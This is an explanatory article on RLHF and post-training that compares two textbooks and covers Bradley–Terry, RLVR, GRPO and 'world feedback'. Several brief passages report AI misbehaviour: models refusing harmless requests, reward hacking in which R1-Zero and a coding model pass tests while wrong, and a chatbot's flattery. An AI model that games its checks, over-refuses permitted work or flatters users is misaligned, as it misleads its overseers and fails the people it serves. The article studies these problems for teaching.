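$$r_w \leftarrow r_w + K\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big), \qquad r_l \leftarrow r_l - K\big(1-\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

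where K sets the size of the step. If the scores are 1.5 and 0.5, the model gives the stronger player a 73% chance. A win for that player moves each score by only 0.27K, while an upset moves each by 0.73K. Training a reward model follows the same rule, except that the step changes the parameters of a network and so shifts the scores of many outputs at once.

Reinforcement learning is optional in this book, and the authors mark the section on its foundations as one that teachers can skip without losing continuity. They treat the limits of each model as core material, with warning boxes throughout, and ask instructors to do the same. Students therefore learn the Bradley–Terry model along with the conditions under which it fails, whereas the InstructGPT paper simply uses it.

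The suggested courses based on the book are less demanding. For a ten-week term, the authors recommend spending a week on each of the two chapters about people who disagree, one on combining preferences and the other on whose preferences matter. For courses in applied AI they suggest only chapters 1, 2 and 4, so an engineer who follows that route may never reach either chapter. The students most likely to study them are those on the route called "Computation and society". Stanford University's *Teaching Materials* has slides for six chapters but separate problem sets for only the first four.

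### A textbook about the pipeline

Lambert began his book in May 2024 and put drafts online as he wrote. Manning published the print edition in July 2026, with 312 pages and 17 chapters. The chapters roughly follow the order in which a laboratory works, from demonstrations to reward models to reinforcement learning, and then to alternatives such as DPO. Later chapters cover data, evaluation and the character of the finished product.

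| Subject | Truong, Haupt and Koyejo | Lambert |
|---|---|---|
| Models of choice | The foundation of the book | Part of the chapter on reward models |
| Reinforcement learning | An optional section on foundations | A long chapter, with code |
| Collecting judgements | Which question to ask next | Interfaces, contracts, sources of bias |
| Reward hacking | No chapter | A chapter on over-optimization |
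| Combining preferences | A chapter | No chapter |
| Whose preferences count | A chapter | No chapter |
| RLVR | No chapter | A chapter on reasoning |

Lambert's chapter on over-optimization covers both the kind that Gao and colleagues measured and a kind that users notice, such as a model refusing harmless requests. His chapter on data has a section on sourcing and contracts. Academics have rarely had this kind of practical knowledge, and the more theoretical book does not aim to provide it.

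Most of the philosophical doubt in Lambert's book appears in the chapter "The Nature of Preferences". According to Manning's outline, the chapter explains why RLHF "will never be a fully solved problem" and what assumptions its setup makes. Lambert draws on philosophy, economics and control theory, and mentions research on pluralistic alignment and personalisation, but the table of contents has no section on voting rules or fairness. He knows that literature, since he and eleven co-authors argued that social choice should guide alignment. He evidently judged that somebody building a model could do without a chapter on it.

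That chapter has also moved. It was second in an early draft, *The Basics of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, then fifth, and is now tenth. Lambert's chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* has moved from 14 to 7. He rearranged the book in January 2026 to match the edition from Manning, which advertises it as one that "avoids irrelevant academic details". The order of teaching is not an order of importance, but a reader who starts at the front now learns how to optimise a reward, and how to do it without human judgement, well before asking what a preference is.

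Neither book has a chapter on annotators' pay or working conditions. For Diyi Yang's 2023 guest lecture on ethics, however, CS329H assigned a reading on whether crowdsourcing is a modern form of exploitation.

### Rewards that a program can check

Lambert divides the years since ChatGPT into rough phases in the slides for a March 2026 lecture, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. In 2023, people outside the laboratories imitated chatbots and tried to reproduce RLHF. In 2024, DPO dominated open models. The third phase, in 2025, centered on RLVR, and the fourth on agents that act over many turns.

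Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check. For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it runs tests on the model's code. The reward is typically 1 for success and 0 for failure. This stage still trains a policy with reinforcement learning, but it doesn't need annotators, comparisons or the Bradley–Terry model.

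GRPO, the algorithm most closely associated with it, shows how little else is needed. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and each answer gets a value, called its advantage, relative to the rest of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

R_i is the reward of answer i. If two of eight answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the correct answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable. If all eight answers are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference from the mean is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. RLVR therefore needs problems that the model can already solve some of the time.

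Lambert and colleagues named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards in 2024 in Tülu 3, an openly published training recipe that made small use of it. By Lambert's round figures, Tülu 3 used about a million items of preference data and only about 10,000 prompts with verifiable rewards. OpenAI's o1, also from 2024, had shown how far this kind of training could go, though OpenAI did not publish its recipe. o1's performance rose with the logarithm of the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, so each tenfold increase added about the same number of points.

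In January 2025, DeepSeek published an account of R1's training and released the model's parameters. Researchers outside the leading American laboratories could now study a strong reasoning model and try to repeat its training, which had been possible with InstructGPT only in theory. R1 soon became teaching material. *RL from Verifiable Rewards*, a chapter in a set of course notes, uses it as the main case study, and Lambert made it the third of his canonical recipes, after InstructGPT and Tülu 3.

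His comparison of the three kinds of reinforcement learning is a good short guide to what changed:

| | Classical reinforcement learning | RLHF | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the reward | The environment | A model of people's preferences | An automatic check |
| Do actions change the situation? | Yes | No | No |
| When the reward comes | At each step | Once per answer | Once per answer |
| Main difficulty | Exploring without wasting effort | Over-optimization | Carrying over to other tasks |

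Lambert is too generous in calling the verifiable reward "exact" and writing that it involves no proxy objective. The check measures exactly whether a program passed its tests, but a program can pass and still be wrong. Models can learn to exploit this gap, as R1-Zero and the programming model of Wen and colleagues did. On tasks with a known answer, RLVR does remove the need to ask whose preferences count and whether annotators' choices reflected their real preferences.

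How much a model can learn from post-training is still in dispute. Lambert favours what he calls the elicitation theory, that post-training mostly draws out abilities the model acquired in pretraining. His example is OLMoE, a small open model whose average test score rose from 38.4 to 45.6 in four months when only the post-training changed. This is good evidence that post-training matters, but it doesn't show whether the new training drew out old abilities or taught new ones, since either would have raised the score. Lambert lists this as an open question for large reinforcement learning runs.

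The reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, a fully open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, or roughly 150,000 processor-hours. Its scores were still rising when the developers had to stop. Verifiable rewards freed universities from paying annotators, which had been one of their main obstacles in 2023, and made the cost of computing the larger obstacle.

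### From RLHF to post-training

Lambert broadened his book as this happened, according to his log of changes. He started the DPO chapter in March 2025, finished a first complete version with a section on reasoning in April, and added extensive material on RLVR in June. In July he added a chapter on tool use, which covers models that call other programs. The title is still *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, but he now describes the book in his summary as an introduction to post-training, with RLHF as the core around which the rest developed.

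Others draw a similar boundary. A more general Manning textbook, with a chapter on training models to reason, introduces RLHF and RLVR as two reinforcement learning stages but implements only RLVR. It presents preference tuning as a separate stage that developers can put before or after reasoning training, or mix with it. At ICML in July 2026, one session of talks was titled "RLHF and Post-training". Its first paper was about reward hacking in reward models learned from human preferences, an older problem that researchers were still studying.

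The agents in Lambert's fourth phase make part of the earlier academic work more relevant than it looked in 2023. An agent that edits files or searches the web changes its own situation with each action, so a mistake at step 3 can ruin step 30. Kaufmann and colleagues had built their survey around control tasks with this difficulty, which developers could ignore while chatbots gave one answer at a time. The broad definition of RLHF did not become the common one, but it describes the newer systems better than a definition based on single answers.

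### Feedback from the world

The name of an ICML workshop in July 2026, RLxF, replaces the H for "human" in RLHF with an x. Its organisers argued that relying only on human signals limits scale, objectivity and the range of tasks. They proposed "world feedback", meaning signals from physical, digital, economic or social systems that reflect the consequences of an agent's actions. ICML's *RLxF* gives energy use, delays, safety records, biological indicators and market responses as examples.

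Their argument about scale is strong. A meter can produce a reading every second, with no annotator to pay. Measurement also works better than human judgment for some outcomes. An annotator looking at a plan for cooling a building cannot tell how much electricity it will use.

The case for objectivity is weaker, because somebody has to choose what to measure and how much each measurement counts. If one way of running a data centre uses 10% less energy but responds 20% more slowly, a developer can measure both differences but still has to decide which matters more. Long-term sustainability, another of the organisers' examples, can't be measured during a training run, so a developer would need a substitute for it. Market responses often reflect people's preferences. A company that rewards a chatbot for keeping subscribers would be using world feedback, and could end up with the flattery that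 OpenAI had to withdraw.

The organisers aimed to treat world feedback as a signal "alongside or beyond human feedback" (ICML, 2026), but did not claim that people could be left out altogether. They listed combining the two kinds of feedback among the research questions. They also accepted short papers with small demonstrations, to include researchers without large amounts of computing power.

### What still needs a person

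In *Lecture 8*, his lecture on preferences, Lambert asks how to improve an ability that nobody knows how to score. He then shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by ChatGPT, and asks which is better. A program can count a poem's syllables, but there is no answer key for its quality.

Open-ended writing requests like these made up nearly half of customers' requests in the InstructGPT data, which dates from before ChatGPT. The mix has surely shifted since then, because agents now do so much programming, but there is still no test suite for advice, explanation or conversation. According to Lambert, even models trained mainly to reason go through a great deal of RLHF.

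In his 2026 slides, Lambert notes that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI, and he describes human preferences as having moved "out of the central gaze of the industry". The third part of the Manning edition of his book describes AI-generated data as increasingly replacing human annotation. Wu's finding that AI judges can be argued out of a choice is a reason for caution about relying on AI feedback.

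Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models With Online Natural Language Feedback*, propose a training method for what they call "fuzzy" domains, where experts can judge well but can review only a few outputs. They train the model against a proxy for the experts' judgement and stop before the model begins to exploit it. They repeat this over several rounds, using experts' comments, which carry more information than a choice between two answers. They expect the proxy to fail eventually, so the timing of the experts' feedback matters.

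People are also still needed one step earlier, to write the tests, choose the measurements and draft the rubrics that automatic systems apply. This takes far fewer people than annotation, but their mistakes have wider effects. An annotator who misjudges a pair of answers spoils one comparison among many thousands. In the Scale AI study, by contrast, about 90% of a rubric's weight went to what an answer included, and the trained model's answers became wordier and less accurate across multiple subjects.
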